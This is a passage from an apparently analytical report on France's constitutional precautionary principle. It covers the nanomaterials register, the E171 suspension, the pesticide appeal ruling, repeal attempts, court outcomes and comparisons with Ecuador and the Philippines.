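A law of July 2010 then created a compulsory register, which opened in January 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year must declare the quantity and its uses, and ANSES manages the data. The first round recorded about 500,000 tonnes made or imported in 2012. Lack of information prompted the register more than any particular finding of harm. In March 2010 Afsset, which merged into ANSES later that year, had called for compulsory tracing of these materials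 because nobody could estimate people's exposure without knowing where the materials were.

The register is inexpensive and suits a clause that puts research first. But ANSES reviewed it in 2020 and found most of the data describing the materials unusable. Officials had tonnages, but often lacked the particle characteristics that toxicologists need to judge a risk. The register does little for risk assessment if nobody checks the declarations.

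### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment that food companies used, under the code E171, in products such as sweets, icing and chewing gum. Some of the powder consists of nanoparticles. The EU had long authorised it, but France suspended its use in food two years before the EU banned it.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | INRA scientists reported early colon lesions in four of eleven rats that had the additive in their drinking water for 100 days | ministers asked ANSES for an opinion |
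| April 2017 | ANSES thought the study could not prove a danger but did not dismiss it | ANSES called for further studies |
| October 2018 | no new official finding | Parliament voted for a suspension in a farm and food law |
| April 2019 | ANSES reviewed 25 newer studies and found nothing to remove the doubt | ministers suspended sales for one year from 1 January 2020 |
| December 2020 | the doubt remained | ministers renewed the suspension for a year |
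| May 2021 | the EU's food safety agency could not rule out damage to DNA, and no longer considered the additive safe | the European Commission prepared a ban |
| January 2022 | the same opinion | the EU banned the additive in food, with a transition until August |

The suspension came three years after the rat study. ANSES took only about three months to give its first opinion, and the rest of the time went to further studies and political argument. In January 2019 the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, declined to sign the order that Parliament had called for, citing conflicting assessments. The government issued the order after ANSES reported in April.

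ANSES advised limiting people's exposure to E171 (titanium dioxide) because doubt about its safety persisted, though it never concluded that the additive was dangerous. The suspension lasted a year at a time, and the additive only provided colour, so consumers lost little. The measure was proportionate even if E171 turns out to be harmless. Its safety is still an open question, since British official advisers looked at much the same evidence and did not share the EU agency's concern. The EU kept titanium dioxide in medicines, where an abrupt ban could have caused shortages.

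The government suspended titanium dioxide under consumer and food law, not Article 5. The feared harm was to people who ate the additive rather than to the environment. Like the annulled maize bans, the suspension was a national emergency measure. The EU agency rejected France's arguments on maize, but it came to share France's doubt about titanium dioxide within a year and a half of the suspension.

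### The 2010 evaluation

The National Assembly evaluated Article 5 five years after it took effect. It gave the work to Alain Gest, from the governing UMP, and Philippe Tourtelier, from the opposition Socialists. They held hearings with lawyers, scientists, philosophers, companies and public bodies, took written contributions, and compared France with Germany, Spain, Italy, Brazil and the United States (Gest and Tourtelier, 2010, *L'évaluation de la mise en œuvre de l'article 5 de la Charte*). The Assemblée nationale's list of hearings includes Maurice Tubiana, who had warned against the clause in 2003. Gest and Tourtelier presented an interim report in May 2010, discussed it at a seminar and in the chamber, and published their conclusions in July.

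This method is good at recording what people thought of the clause but much weaker at measuring the clause's effects, because the rapporteurs did not count the projects that officials refused or abandoned.

*Principe de précaution*, the official summary by Gest and Tourtelier (2010), reports that researchers hardly mentioned the constitutional text and had the same concerns as before 2005. They saw little effect on their work except in biotechnology, where they called the effect drastic. Companies had mostly absorbed the principle as part of the business environment, but feared that authorities would use it excessively. According to *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, the rapporteurs told deputies that European law would have caused the same problem without Article 5.

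Their main criticism was of how France organised precaution. Authorities need to spot a plausible risk, commission research on it and weigh the benefits and risks of possible measures, but France did this differently in each field and not always systematically. According to the summary, precautionary measures are also hard to reverse because they tend to make a suspected risk look real, so the public may not accept a measure's withdrawal even when newer evidence no longer supports the measure.

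The rapporteurs advised leaving Article 5 alone and proposed a single procedure for environmental and health risks:

1. One body decides whether a suspected risk is plausible. If it is, the body appoints an independent lead (*référent*) to run the file.
2. Specialists assess the risk, while economists, sociologists and ethicists assess what the technology is worth to society.
3. The lead prompts a public debate based on these assessments.
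4. Public authorities decide on research and on provisional, proportionate measures.

Under the existing arrangements, a company or worried resident may have to deal with several ministries and agencies, none of which is responsible for the whole file. A named lead would have solved this problem. The proposal also kept scientists' work separate from the views of interested groups, a boundary that caused trouble at the High Council for Biotechnologies.

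### What became of the named lead

Kosciusko-Morizet accepted the four steps in December 2010, less than a month after becoming environment minister. The research ministry agreed too. Both were willing to give the first step to an existing advisory body, the Committee for Prevention and Precaution, but they disagreed about who should control the committee. Kosciusko-Morizet wanted it to stay with the environment ministry, and the research ministry wanted it to serve several ministries or answer directly to the prime minister.

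The health ministry did not take part. It acknowledged two letters, but Gest and Tourtelier never managed to discuss the proposal with its staff, who apparently felt that neither precaution nor expert assessment concerned them. Yet most of the disputes were about health. The ministry was already reluctant in 1996, when it objected to the government's idea of calling the new committee "Health and Environment".

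The Assemblée nationale then adopted the plan as its *Résolution sur la mise en œuvre du principe de précaution* on 1 February 2012. The resolution calls for an independent lead who accounts publicly for each phase, and for a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Under the resolution, authorities should re-evaluate measures regularly but keep them while the science remains inconclusive and the risk is too serious to impose on society. In *Lumières du principe de précaution*, the legal scholar Naim-Gesbert thought the resolution deserved notice. A resolution only expresses the Assembly's wishes, however, and Parliament did not turn this one into a statute.

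Parliament did legislate on part of the problem. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2013) records a January debate on a bill about independent expertise and the protection of whistleblowers. The resulting law of April 2013 created a national commission that receives warnings about public health and the environment and passes them to ministers, but it does not appoint anyone to manage a case afterwards.

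### The pesticide ruling

The European Commission approves a pesticide's active substance, and national authorities then assess each product that contains it (Prud'homme 2025, *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant à interdire l'importation en France*). In the *Justice pour le Vivant* (Justice for the Living) case, five environmental associations argued that ANSES, the French authority, did these assessments badly and that the state was liable for the resulting ecological damage.

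A Paris court accepted in 2023 that the pesticide assessments had shortcomings but refused to order a reform, according to Notre Affaire à Tous (2025), one of the claimants. On 3 September 2025 the city's administrative court of appeal, the CAA de Paris (2025), found the state at fault and ordered it to assess pesticides in light of the latest science, particularly their effects on species they are not meant to kill.

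The court relied on evidence from the state's own institutions. A 2017 inspectorate report noted that ANSES assessed each product separately, although a field may receive several. In 2022 two public research institutes reported that the assessments ignored indirect effects, such as those passed along the food chain. In 2023 ANSES's own scientific council advised it not to rely only on the EU's official guidance documents, which lag well behind research.

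The clearest example involved bees. ANSES considered a 2013 guidance document from the EU's food safety agency the most suitable method, but the Commission had never adopted it and ANSES only recommended it, so companies could still use the older 2002 method. The court concluded that ANSES did not systematically use the most recent data.

The Paris judges based their finding of fault on the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation, as the EU Court of Justice has interpreted it. That regulation fully harmonises the procedure, so France cannot write different rules, but it requires national authorities to use the most reliable and recent science. The claimants had also invoked Article 5, but the judges decided the point under EU law because they held that the EU's precautionary principle gives at least equivalent protection.

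The court based its order on the French Civil Code, which lets a judge require reasonable measures to prevent or stop ecological damage. The Constitutional Council had held in 2021 that the Code's rules on ecological damage implement Article 4 of the Charter, on repairing harm. Article 5 therefore contributed very little to the strongest court order on precaution that French environmental groups have won.

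The associations won only part of their case, and each received a symbolic euro. The appeal court annulled the lower court's order to bring pesticide use back into line with national reduction targets, because the first trial had been procedurally irregular and the targets were not binding. It found no proven fault over water pollution. It also refused to order repair of the damage, because the associations had not specified any repair measures.

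The court required ANSES's timetable for re-examining authorisations by March 2026 and gave the state until September 2027 to change its assessments and, where necessary, re-examine the affected products. The ministry had two months to appeal to the Council of State, but such an appeal does not suspend an order unless the judges grant a stay. PAN Europe (2025), a network that campaigns against pesticides, expected the review to cover hundreds of authorisations and called the ruling a victory for science. The farmers' union Coordination Rurale (*Condamnation de l'ANSES*, 2025) spoke of an institutional failure at the expense of French farming.

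*Proposition de loi visant à abroger la loi n° 2025-794* (Salmon, Guhl and colleagues, 2025), a Senate bill proposed eight days after the ruling, would write part of the ruling into law. It would require ANSES to consider the latest science and the combined effects of pesticides, and would forbid the agency to seek or receive instructions from the government. This independence from government matters more now that the 2026 farm law leaves ANSES to decide on exceptions for two banned insecticides. Growers and ministers want quick decisions, but the court's order calls for a more demanding assessment.

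### Do officials over-apply precaution to avoid blame?

Officials have an incentive to be too careful. If they approve something harmful, the victims are visible, but few people notice the benefits lost when they block something safe. Critics often cite France's purchase of H1N1 influenza vaccines in 2009 as an example. The government ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010. Less than a tenth of the population was vaccinated.

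The economist Claude Le Pen told a National Assembly inquiry that the government responded excessively because it feared doing too little. Le Pen directly blamed the constitutional principle, arguing that nobody can make a response proportionate to an unknown risk.

But Article 5 did not govern the purchase, because the virus threatened human health, not the environment, and the pandemic was an established risk. Gest and Tourtelier classed the campaign as prevention, and several deputies asked the inquiry to delete its references to precaution. The inquiry's rapporteur, Jean-Pierre Door, accepted that the risk was established but kept the word "precaution" because nobody knew at first how severe the virus would be.

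The order was defensible when the government placed it, because the government planned two doses for each person and did not yet know how dangerous the virus was. The deputy Catherine Lemorton raised the harder question of why ministers had persisted after September, when data from the southern hemisphere pointed to a milder virus. Le Pen answered that governments dislike changing course for fear of unsettling the public. On that account, the government failed to review its decision, and Article 5's requirement that measures be provisional is meant to ensure such review. The director general of health, Didier Houssin, likewise told the inquiry that the authorities must be able to slow down when the situation requires it.

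The Mediator scandal, by contrast, involved too little precaution. Mediator was a drug whose active ingredient, benfluorex, damaged heart valves. In 1999 a regional monitoring centre reported a case of a rare and fatal lung disease in a patient taking it, but the medicines agency did not suspend the drug until November 2009. Government inspectors concluded that the agency would have withdrawn it in 1999 if it had applied precaution, and wrote that the benefit of the doubt had gone to companies and not to patients.

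The agency, Afssaps, replied that it feared losing in court. Manufacturers had challenged its earlier withdrawals of appetite suppressants, and that process began in 1999 and ended only in 2004 and 2005. It added that the Charter had given it no extra legal room, because judges still checked whether each measure was strictly proportionate to the evidence. The agency was defending its own record, so it had reason to stress these constraints. Its new management later acknowledged that EU law already required it to suspend a drug when new data raised serious doubts about safety and made the balance of benefits and risks unfavourable. Still, the case shows that fear of litigation can make officials too permissive as well as too strict.

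Blame avoidance also predates the Charter. In the contaminated blood scandal, courts convicted health officials in the 1990s, and three former ministers stood trial in 1999. Administrative judges had also developed their own duty of precaution in health matters before 2005. An official who refuses a risky project today may be thinking of those precedents or of press coverage, and the motive will rarely be recorded in the file.

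The evidence that Article 5 made officials more timid therefore consists mostly of testimony and a few disputed cases. Better evidence would come from comparing refusals and abandoned projects before and after 2005, in France and in similar countries without such a clause.

The clearest evidence of this kind of caution concerns politicians. During the 2011 shale gas debate, the deputy Claude Gatignol cited the precautionary principle in proposing to suspend fracking for one year while a national commission evaluated it. The bill's rapporteur, Michel Havard, preferred a ban because he considered it legally clearer and justified by the risks already identified. Another deputy, Jean-Pierre Nicolas, warned that public emotion would make the ban hard to lift. Gest and Tourtelier observed that members of Parliament found it difficult to justify reopening a measure that their constituents wanted.

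## Did the clause slow innovation in France?

Critics have argued since 2008 that Article 5 holds back French research and industry, and since 2013 they have tried at least eight times to remove or rewrite it, so far without success. Their case rests mostly on testimony, and the court record gives it little support. But the harm they fear most, projects that officials and companies quietly drop, would never reach a court.

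### What the critics claim

In January 2008, a commission on French growth chaired by the economist Jacques Attali made the first official case against the clause. It argued that the precautionary principle's constitutional rank created legal uncertainty, weighed on the decisions authorities take to protect the public, and risked inhibiting basic and applied research (quoted in Michoux, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues, 2026, *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à remplacer le principe de précaution*). The commission called it an obstacle to growth. This was a forecast, because the Constitutional Council had not yet ruled on Article 5 and the first ban on GM maize was still weeks away.

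The industrialist Louis Gallois made a narrower complaint in a 2012 report to the government on competitiveness. He thought people too often questioned technical progress by interpreting the principle broadly, even abusively. He blamed this interpretation more than the text, and wrote that the principle should stimulate research.

Woerth, Abad and colleagues (2014), in *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à retirer le principe de précaution*, gave the fullest explanation of how the clause is supposed to slow innovation. They argued that the principle is vaguely defined and that its constitutional rank stops Parliament from improving the definition. They also blamed it for adding to a climate of distrust that leads researchers to give up experiments. They wanted to take the principle out of the Constitution and keep it in ordinary law, where Parliament could redefine it. They cited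 the cancer specialist Maurice Tubiana, who told a parliamentary hearing in 2009 that polls showed the principle had increased fear of technology.

Their two main French examples are weak. The first was the acquittal in Colmar of activists who had destroyed INRA's experimental vines, but the Court of Cassation quashed the acquittal a year later. The second was shale gas. They wrote that a precautionary ban had stopped France even from locating its deposits, but the Constitutional Council had held eight months earlier that the fracking ban was not a precautionary measure.

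The campaign revived in 2026. On 2 April Arnaud Rousseau, president of the farmers' union FNSEA, told its congress that the union wanted to replace the precautionary principle with an innovation principle, Meshaka reports. In 2019 the union had asked only for tighter limits on the precautionary principle.

The European Risk Forum, a business-funded think tank, proposed the innovation principle in a 2013 open letter to the heads of the EU institutions. According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, the forum asked policymakers to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a policy or regulation. The principle has no basis in the EU treaties. An authority could make that assessment and still comply with Article 5, so the forum's version does not require abolishing precaution.

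Kasbarian, Ronceret and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Amendement n° 102* to repeal Article 5, arguing that it had encouraged preventive blocking and litigation and had replaced proportionality with a demand for zero risk. Michoux and colleagues say that farmers, companies and local councils have had projects stopped without being offered an alternative. Neither group names a project or gives a figure. The complaint about proportionality is also odd, because Article 5 itself requires proportionate measures and the Council of State checks that precautions are not excessive.

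### The attempts to repeal or rewrite Article 5

| Date | Proposal | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013, again in June 2014 | remove the clause's constitutional rank | did not pass |
| November 2013 | balance precaution with an innovation principle | did not pass |
| December 2013 | Senate bill linking precaution to innovation | Senate adopted it in May 2014; it stalled in the National Assembly |
| Late 2014 | rename the principle "responsible innovation" | National Assembly rejected it |
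| 2018 | the same change of name, by amendment | sponsors did not move it |
| February 2026 | repeal Article 5, by amendments to two other bills | law committee rejected them |
| June 2026 | replace the word "precaution" with "responsibility" | sent to the law committee |

Jean Bizet's Senate bill went furthest. It passed by 290 votes to 44, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une proposition de loi adoptée au Sénat*. The law committee's version would have required authorities to promote scientific knowledge, innovation and technical progress, and precautionary measures to have a reasonable economic cost. The text that Gélard steered through the Senate also added that authorities would act "in the conditions defined by law". That addition might have mattered more than the rest. The 1995 Barnier law had achieved little because it depended on other laws, and the Senate's wording could have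 brought back that defect.

The National Assembly received the bill on 28 May 2014 and referred it to its law committee (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle adoptée par le Sénat*, 2014). It appears to have stayed there, as Gélard had expected. He thought the change too slight for the referendum it would have needed. Between 1967 and 2013, one chamber or the other had adopted eight such proposals, and none had become part of the Constitution. He defended the vote as a symbolic gesture that would help explain the principle.

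The next bill, also from Woerth and Abad, would have kept Article 5 and changed only the principle's name. Buis (2014), in *Avis fait au nom de la commission du développement durable*, objected that the same rule would then have one name in the Constitution and another in EU law and French statutes, so judges would have to decide whether the new name carried a new meaning. She also warned that a principle of "responsible" innovation would push the state to define irresponsible innovation in advance. She noted that the right-wing opposition was attacking a clause it had written, and that the left now had to defend it. Deputies adopted *Amendement n° 6* (Roumegas, Abeille and colleagues, 2014), which deleted the bill's only article, and the bill was rejected on 4 December 2014 (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à instaurer un principe d'innovation responsable*,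 2014). During the 2018 debate on constitutional reform, Bonnivard, Reiss and colleagues proposed the same change of name in *Amendement n° CL513* but did not defend it in committee.

The February 2026 amendments look partly like parliamentary tactics. Their sponsors attached them to two constitutional bills that the Greens had put on the agenda, one on citizens' referendums and the other on foreigners' right to vote in local elections. In *Amendement n° 261*, Kasbarian, Ronceret and colleagues also proposed denying that vote to citizens of countries that allow GM crops. The law committee rejected the repeal amendments on 11 February (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026). The full chamber probably never voted on them. Both bills came late in the agenda for 12 February, and deputies were still on the day's second bill at the end of that afternoon (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu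 intégral, 2e séance du jeudi 12 février 2026*, 2026).

Buis's objection also applies to the June 2026 bill, which only replaces the word "precaution" with "responsibility". Authorities would still have to organise risk assessments and adopt provisional and proportionate measures. If this duty under Article 5 has paralysed anyone, the bill would not help them.

### What the Senate learned from its witnesses

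The Senate passed its bill relying on a report by Gélard that found nothing wrong with how courts applied the clause. All his witnesses thought judges had been measured, so he attributed the harm to a public that takes precaution to mean a duty not to act, and to decision-makers who share that view or fear it. In his account, authorities and companies censor themselves because they expect hostile media coverage and a string of lawsuits, even ones that would fail.

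Gélard's closest comparison was the 1986 law on the French coast, which Parliament meant to reconcile protection with development but which often froze development. The law is a plausible precedent for a balanced text having an unbalanced effect, but it is only an analogy, and Gélard conceded that the deterrent effect of precaution was hard to measure. Gélard, who had been the Senate's rapporteur on the Charter in 2004, regretted that Parliament had adopted it without an impact study.

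If people misread the clause, rewording it is at best a form of public education. The law professor Yves Jégouzo told Gélard that the proposed changes had hardly any legal use. Gélard largely agreed, but recommended the bill for its teaching value. Amending the Constitution is a slow and expensive way to inform people. A circular to prefects and mayors explaining what the Council of State requires would have reached the people who were supposedly censoring themselves, without a referendum.

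### How the rulings came out

The disputes over crops, networks, shale gas and pesticides produced the following results.

| Technology | Court and year | Outcome | Deciding ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Constitutional Council, 2008 | law permitting cultivation upheld, apart from two provisions on confidentiality | Article 5 satisfied |
| GM maize | Council of State, 2011, 2013, 2016 | three bans annulled | EU rules on emergency measures |
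| GM maize | Constitutional Council, 2014 | permanent ban upheld | Article 5 irrelevant to a permanent ban |
| Herbicide-tolerant crops | Council of State, 2020 | moratorium refused, further assessment ordered | precautionary principle |
| Power line | Council of State, 2013 | project approval upheld | Article 5 satisfied |
| Phone masts | Council of State, 2010 | permit upheld | Article 5: no manifest error |
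| Phone masts | Council of State, 2011 | mayors' general rules rejected | mayors lacked the power |
| Phone masts | Council of State, 2012 | mayor's refusal overturned | Article 5: no specific evidence of risk |
| Smart meters | Council of State, 2013, 2019 | national rules upheld, local suspension rejected | exposure limits met; commune lacked the power |
| 5G | Council of State, 2021 | challenges rejected | EU precautionary principle satisfied |
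| Shale gas | Constitutional Council, 2013 | permanent ban upheld | freedom of enterprise; Article 5 inoperative |
| Neonicotinoids | Constitutional Council, 2020, 2025, 2026 | exception upheld, then struck down, then upheld with reservations | Article 1 |
| Pesticide assessment | Paris appeal court, 2025 | state ordered to improve its methods | EU pesticide regulation and Civil Code |

The Constitutional Council has never struck down a statute under Article 5, alone or alongside another ground, though opponents have asked it to. In July 2025 the left-wing Ecologist, LFI-NFP and GDR parliamentary groups argued Article 5 under its own heading in their referral of the Duplomb law, and Notre Affaire à Tous (2026) invoked it the following summer against the new exception.

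The technology went ahead in every case that the top courts decided on Article 5 itself: the GM crops law, the power line, and the two mast disputes of 2010 and 2012. Some projects did stop, but for other reasons. The most the Council of State did on precautionary grounds in these disputes was order more study.

In a 2009 ruling that critics often cite, the Versailles judges who ordered Bouygues Telecom to take down a mast relied on the law of neighbourhood nuisance rather than the clause. Buis adds that they also faulted the company for not taking measures that were technically possible, as its industry's agreements with some communes showed. She found no civil or criminal judgment against anyone based on the precautionary principle itself.

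The clearest exception is a lower-court ruling. In January 2019 the Lyon administrative court annulled ANSES's authorisation of Roundup Pro 360, a glyphosate-based weedkiller, because it considered that the agency had misjudged the risks in light of Article 5. An appeal court upheld the annulment in 2021. This ruling led the FNSEA and Jeunes Agriculteurs to demand tighter limits on the clause and to call precaution a "principle of inaction". So the clause can lead to a company losing a product authorisation, though in this case the complaint was that the agency had not properly assessed the product, which is the failure Article 5 was written to address.

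The tally counts only disputes that went to court, and mostly those that reached the highest courts, so it leaves out companies that never applied for a permit.

### Neighbours without a clause

If Article 5 explained France's caution, countries without such a clause should have behaved differently. Gélard looked for other national constitutions that mention the precautionary principle and found none in Europe. The constitutions of Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Portugal omit it.

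Germany and Italy banned the GM maize MON810, as France did, while Spain became Europe's main grower. When the 2015 directive allowed member states to opt out of GM cultivation, France was one of seventeen that did so for all or most of their territory. The constitutional text does not predict whether a country restricted GM crops. Farm structure, the pressure from maize borers and the strength of the anti-GMO movement are more likely explanations.

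Shale gas shows a similar pattern. Bulgaria banned fracking in January 2012 after street protests. The Dutch government paused shale drilling in 2013 and later ruled it out. Germany passed a law in 2016 that prohibited fracking in shale but let the regional governments approve up to four scientific test wells, and required the federal parliament to review the ban in 2021. Although Germany's constitution has no precautionary clause, its law is closer to the research and revision that Article 5 describes than France's ban, which had no review date.

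Poland, by contrast, encouraged exploration. International companies drilled there, found the results disappointing and left. France may therefore have lost less than the estimates of its reserves suggest, though nobody can know without drilling.

These comparisons make it likely that France would have restricted both technologies without the clause. They cannot rule out a smaller effect, such as a ban that came sooner or lasted longer because ministers could cite the Constitution. All these countries were also bound by the EU treaty's precautionary principle, so the comparisons don't show what a country with no precautionary rule would have done.

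### Studies that count

Two bodies of quantitative research come up regularly in this debate. Neither measures a constitutional clause.

For the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had presented as regulation against a harmless product or a nonexistent risk. Hansen and Tickner found that only four were false alarms: the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, fears about food irradiation, and the response to a blight of American maize. In most of the others, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, or the authorities had never regulated.

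This is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. It does not give a rate of false alarms in regulation generally, because the sample came from cases critics had chosen to complain about. Cases with unsettled science could also turn out to be false alarms later. The study does not cover inventions that nobody pursued. Its cases come from several countries and decades, and most did not involve a constitutional clause. The agency that published it also supports precaution. According to the OECD, the agency holds that by the time there is strong proof of causation, the harm has usually spread further than people first noticed.

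In work later collected in *The Reality of Precaution*, Jonathan Wiener, James Hammitt and colleagues tested whether Europe is more precautionary than the United States. Earlier comparisons had relied on famous disputes such as hormone-treated beef. Wiener's team listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average across the risks. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but for individual risks the most common pattern was no change in relative strictness.

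The random sample makes this the stronger design, and the results suggest that a government's official commitment to precaution is a poor guide to how strictly it regulates. The study is of limited use for judging Article 5 because the data stop the year before the Charter took effect, Europe appears as a single block, and the scores measure how strict rules were, not their effect on research or investment.

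The French debate has proceeded without any measurement of the clause's effect on patents, research spending or investment. None of the repeal texts of 2014 and 2026 cites one. The closest thing to a long statistical series covers GM field trials, which began to collapse across the EU years before the Charter.

The economic argument against precaution does not depend on such data. Critics cited by the OECD say that the principle ignores the opportunity cost of progress that never happens. French law addresses part of this, because the Council of State weighs a project's value when it judges precautions. The OECD thinks the risk of paralysis is greatest when politicians use the principle to decide whether to allow a technology, and smaller when regulators use it to decide how to introduce one. It imagines a regulator who knows about climate change and has to decide whether to approve the first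 steam engine. The regulator might forbid it, and industry would then not have lifted people out of poverty. Pilot projects and regular reviews would have worked better than either approving the engine outright or forbidding it.

That distinction fits the French record. Article 5 governs how to proceed under uncertainty, and where courts enforced it as written, the projects continued with added precautions. The bans on fracking and GM maize were yes-or-no decisions by Parliament, which the Constitutional Council held to be outside the clause's scope.

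### Testing the chilling effect

The remaining part of the paralysis thesis is the claim that officials, researchers and investors abandon projects because they expect the clause to cause trouble, regardless of how courts would rule. Some probably do. Biotechnology researchers told the National Assembly's 2010 evaluation that the effect on their field was drastic, and their account deserves consideration because they work in that field.

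The claim that the clause slowed innovation is hard to test because abandoned projects are seldom documented, and the people who remember them often have a stake in the answer. Article 5 also took effect throughout France on the same day, so no French region can serve as a comparison. Companies that avoided GM crops had other reasons to do so, including EU authorisation rules, activists who tore up plots and supermarkets' reluctance to sell the products. Officials also feared blame before the Charter, so part of any chilling effect would predate 2005.

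The hypothesis can still be tested. If the legal duty deters people, refusals and withdrawals in French environmental fields should have risen after 2005 relative to both neighbouring countries and French activities outside the clause, such as medical devices. If the word "precaution" deters them, as Gélard's account implies, refusals and withdrawals should also have risen in health, where Article 5 does not directly apply. In that case, renaming the principle might help, although EU law and French statutes would still use the old word.

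Researchers could compare refusal rates and waiting times for phone masts before and after 19 July 2010, when the Council of State brought Article 5 into planning law. That is a sharper date than 2005, and communes hold dated records of the permits they grant and refuse. Researchers could use other small structures as a control, and would need to allow for rulings in 2011 and 2012 that cut back mayors' power to refuse masts. For GM crops, the EU's register of notified field trials would show whether France's share of European trials fell after 2005 by more than activism and the EU freeze can explain.

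An experiment would give better evidence of why officials refuse applications. Researchers could give several hundred French officials the same fictional application, with an uncertain environmental risk, and randomly vary whether the accompanying legal note quotes Article 5, the 1995 statute or neither. If those who read Article 5 refused more often, or ordered fewer studies before refusing, the critics would have their first direct evidence. If they ordered more studies and refused no more often, the clause would be working as its drafters intended. The experiment would cost little, but officials answering a questionnaire would not face the local press coverage that a real decision can attract.

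Repeal would provide another test. Three candidates for the presidency in 2027 want to remove the principle from the Constitution, but it would still apply through the EU treaty and the 1995 statute. A fall in refusals and waiting times after repeal would therefore be evidence that constitutional rank had mattered. The comparison would work only if ministries began recording refusals, withdrawals and their reasons before repeal, which is close to the impact study Gélard thought Parliament should have had in 2005.

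## What happened under other constitutions that contain or imply precaution?

Ecuador's 2008 constitution imposes a stricter precautionary duty than France's. Ecuador's Constitutional Court used it to void a mining permit in 2021, whereas France's highest courts have never stopped a project under Article 5. Judges in the Philippines, India and Brazil read precaution into general environmental rights, with very different results. Switzerland, Mexico and Ecuador (in a separate article) wrote bans on genetically modified crops into their constitutions.

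### Ecuador's duty to restrict

| | France, Article 5 | Ecuador, Articles 73 and 396 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | damage that is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible | activities that may cause extinction or destroy ecosystems; any doubt about environmental impact, even with no scientific evidence of damage |
| Duty | organise a risk assessment and adopt measures | adopt "precautionary and restrictive" measures that are effective and timely |
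| Risk assessment | required | not mentioned |
| Limits on the measures | provisional and proportionate | none stated |

The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021) brought Ecuador's constitution closer to France's Article 5 by requiring a risk of serious and irreversible damage as well as scientific uncertainty. But it defined uncertainty to include ignorance, where nobody knows what the effects might be, and Gélard had ruled that out for France. The ruling's examples also include asbestos, which Kosciusko-Morizet had said fell outside Article 5.

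The case concerned Los Cedros, a 6,400-hectare cloud forest in the north-west that the state has protected since 1994. In 2017 the mining ministry granted the state company ENAMI two concessions that largely overlapped the forest. The environment ministry then approved initial exploration through a registration, the permit for low-impact projects. The municipality of Cotacachi sued. In 2019 a provincial court found that officials had failed to consult local communities, but neither that court nor the trial judge considered the municipality's precautionary argument.

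ENAMI argued that the effects of mining were well known, so the principle of prevention applied rather than precaution. The Constitutional Court replied that nobody knew what mining would do to this particular forest, where scientists had recorded 236 orchid species and had not yet studied the bats. It found that officials had entered data into a computer system, which issued the registration automatically. The company's environmental plan mostly copied legal provisions.

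The judges held that Article 73 creates an obligation rather than an optional power. They placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. They also applied a constitutional rule that presumes a claimant's allegations true unless the public body disproves them. They described precautionary decisions as "in principle final", whereas Article 5 calls for provisional measures. The court voided the registration, and mining in the forest is now prohibited, according to the Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights' *Rights of Nature Victory in Ecuador*.

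The burden may be impossible to meet. The court faulted the respondents for not providing evidence that mining would do no irreversible harm, but it also thought the forest too complex for researchers to adequately study the probable impact of mining there. A company in that position cannot succeed by commissioning better research, which Article 5 is designed to encourage.

A French court might well have annulled the permit too. Under the Stop THT test, judges check whether an assessment took place, and the ministry had done no serious assessment at Los Cedros. Unlike the developer at Los Cedros, though, a French developer could then have returned with a proper study. The Los Cedros ruling protected a place and did not restrict mining as a technology. The court said that judges must apply precaution case by case and that a ban is only one of the available measures.

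Agustín Grijalva, the judge who drafted the ruling, later reflected on it in *Rights of Nature and the right to a healthy environment*, writing that judges must examine the evidence impartially but ultimately take a position based on their own reading of the law and the facts. By his account, the court decides for itself how to handle uncertain science. In November 2025, Ecuadorian voters rejected a proposal to call an assembly to replace the constitution behind the ruling.

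### The Philippines: eggplant and golden rice

The Philippine constitution of 1987 protects the people's right to a balanced and healthful ecology but does not mention precaution. The Supreme Court added the precautionary principle in 2010, in its procedural rules for environmental cases. When a causal link lacks full scientific certainty, judges must apply the principle and give the constitutional right the benefit of the doubt. The same rules created the writ of *kalikasan* (nature), a court order against large-scale environmental harm.

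In April 2012 Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG petitioned for this writ against field trials of Bt eggplant, which the University of the Philippines Los Baños had engineered to resist a caterpillar that bores into the fruit and shoots. The appeal court stopped the trials in 2013, and the Philippine Supreme Court upheld that decision on 8 December 2015. The Supreme Court also voided the 2002 rules on GMOs and froze all new applications, even for contained research, until the government wrote new rules. Vistan (2016) quotes the court's reasoning that precaution shifts the burden of evidence onto those who want to change the status quo. Vistan notes elsewhere that the country had no statute on GMOs, so the judges were reviewing an order that the agriculture department had issued under other laws.

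On 26 July 2016, after nine motions for reconsideration, the Philippine Supreme Court (2016) set aside its own decision because the university had finished the trials and its permits had expired before the appeal court ruled in 2013. It added that ruling on the merits would hold back research, since data from the trials could help settle the safety question. In a separate opinion, Justice Leonen urged judges to show "principled restraint" and leave policy to the other branches of government.

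The 2015 decision still led to a better assessment procedure, though it was the shortest-lived ruling in this group and temporarily froze even laboratory work. By the time the court reversed itself, five government departments had issued new joint rules that addressed the defects it had identified. As the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) recounts, the new rules adopted international risk-assessment guidelines and required officials to publish applications online. They also barred scientists who worked for applicants from the review panel and gave a local elected official a seat on the committee overseeing each trial.

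The two crops returned to court under the new rules. Golden rice, developed by the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) and the International Rice Research Institute, contains beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. According to PhilRice, officials approved it for commercial propagation in July 2021. MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022, and it sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence.

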